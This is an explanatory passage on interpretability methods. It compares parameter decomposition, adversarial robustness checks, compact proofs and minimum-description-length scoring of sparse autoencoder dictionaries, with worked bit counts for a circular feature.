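This could test whether features are one-dimensional, but Braun and colleagues left multidimensional features to future work. Bushnaq and colleagues developed a method for clustering the pieces but rarely used it, because individual pieces were usually interpretable. That is only weak evidence for one-dimensional features, since the decomposition produces rank-one pieces for any network.

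Parameter decomposition is better suited to describing how layers connect than to testing how a network stores features. The pieces it produces always add up to the weights, so it has no equivalent of a crosscoder's reconstruction error. If too many pieces matter at each token, the network may not be modular, but this does not show whether its features are directions.

The adversary makes the method resemble a compact proof, because both deal with worst cases. It also rules out a trivial solution in which every training input has its own component, built to give the right output for that input alone. Keeping only the relevant component would reproduce every output but explain nothing. The adversary can expose this by leaving some of the other components in place, since they would then interfere.

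A search that finds no harmful combination does not prove that none exists. After about 20 steps, the adversary had changed the model's predictions by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.83, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is 0 if they are identical. After 320 steps, the divergence had reached 40.2, so removing pieces that supposedly did not matter could drastically change the output.

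Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this but doubt that complete robustness is desirable. They describe a theoretical case in which an adversary combines random interference from unused parts of a network until the output changes. Structureless noise causes the same difficulty for compact proofs. Gross and colleagues consider it a gap in understanding when nobody can explain the noise. Bushnaq and colleagues are willing to leave such noise out of a description of the model, because the shorter description still predicts the model's behaviour in almost every case that matters in practice.

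They also have not solved the problem of nonlinear interactions. Their graphs show how strongly one piece influences another, but not what the neurons compute from several pieces together. A preliminary analysis, which they call far from definitive, suggests that the pieces interact more simply than in the worst case.

### Scoring a dictionary in bits

One can also judge a dictionary by how much it compresses the activations. Kola Ayonrinde, Michael Pearce and Lee Sharkey proposed this view of SAEs in 2024, based on the minimum description length principle. A full score counts the bits needed for the decoder vectors, the latents of each token, and the remaining error. Adding latents increases the bits needed for the decoder, so a larger dictionary is worthwhile only if it saves more bits than that on the latents and the error. Gross and Agrawal count information similarly, including the decoder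 and the stored latents but not the encoder.

The shortest description of a network's activations does not reliably reveal its features, because it can change with the amount of data while the network stays the same. For the circular feature, a dictionary of 32 directions at a fixed strength takes 5 bits to specify which direction is active, with an error of at most 0.10. A dictionary of four directions with two active latents takes 8 bits to store both coordinates at 16 levels each, with an error of at most 0.09. The larger dictionary saves 3 bits per token, but its 28 extra decoder vectors take about 344,000 bits in a 768-dimensional stream at 16 bits per number. The smaller dictionary therefore gives the shorter description until the feature has appeared on about 115,000 tokens, and after that the larger one does.

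The result also depends on what one wants to describe. Bushnaq and colleagues note that SAEs are meant to give a short description of the activations, while their own method is meant to give a short description of the weights in use. They would ultimately like a short description of the computation itself, but have no general measure of how simple a piece of computation is.

Gross told Filan that a compact proof compresses the record of running the network on every data point, not the network itself. A dictionary with many more latents than the stream has dimensions can be larger than what it describes and still shorten this record, if few latents are active at a time. For the circle, the dictionary that gives the shortest proof can also differ from the one that needs the fewest bits. If the crosscoder has 1,000 other latents, the 28 extra directions add about 28,000 pairs to check. At 115,000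 tokens, checking them takes far more computation than decoding a second latent each time, so the four directions give a shorter proof even where they no longer need fewer bits.
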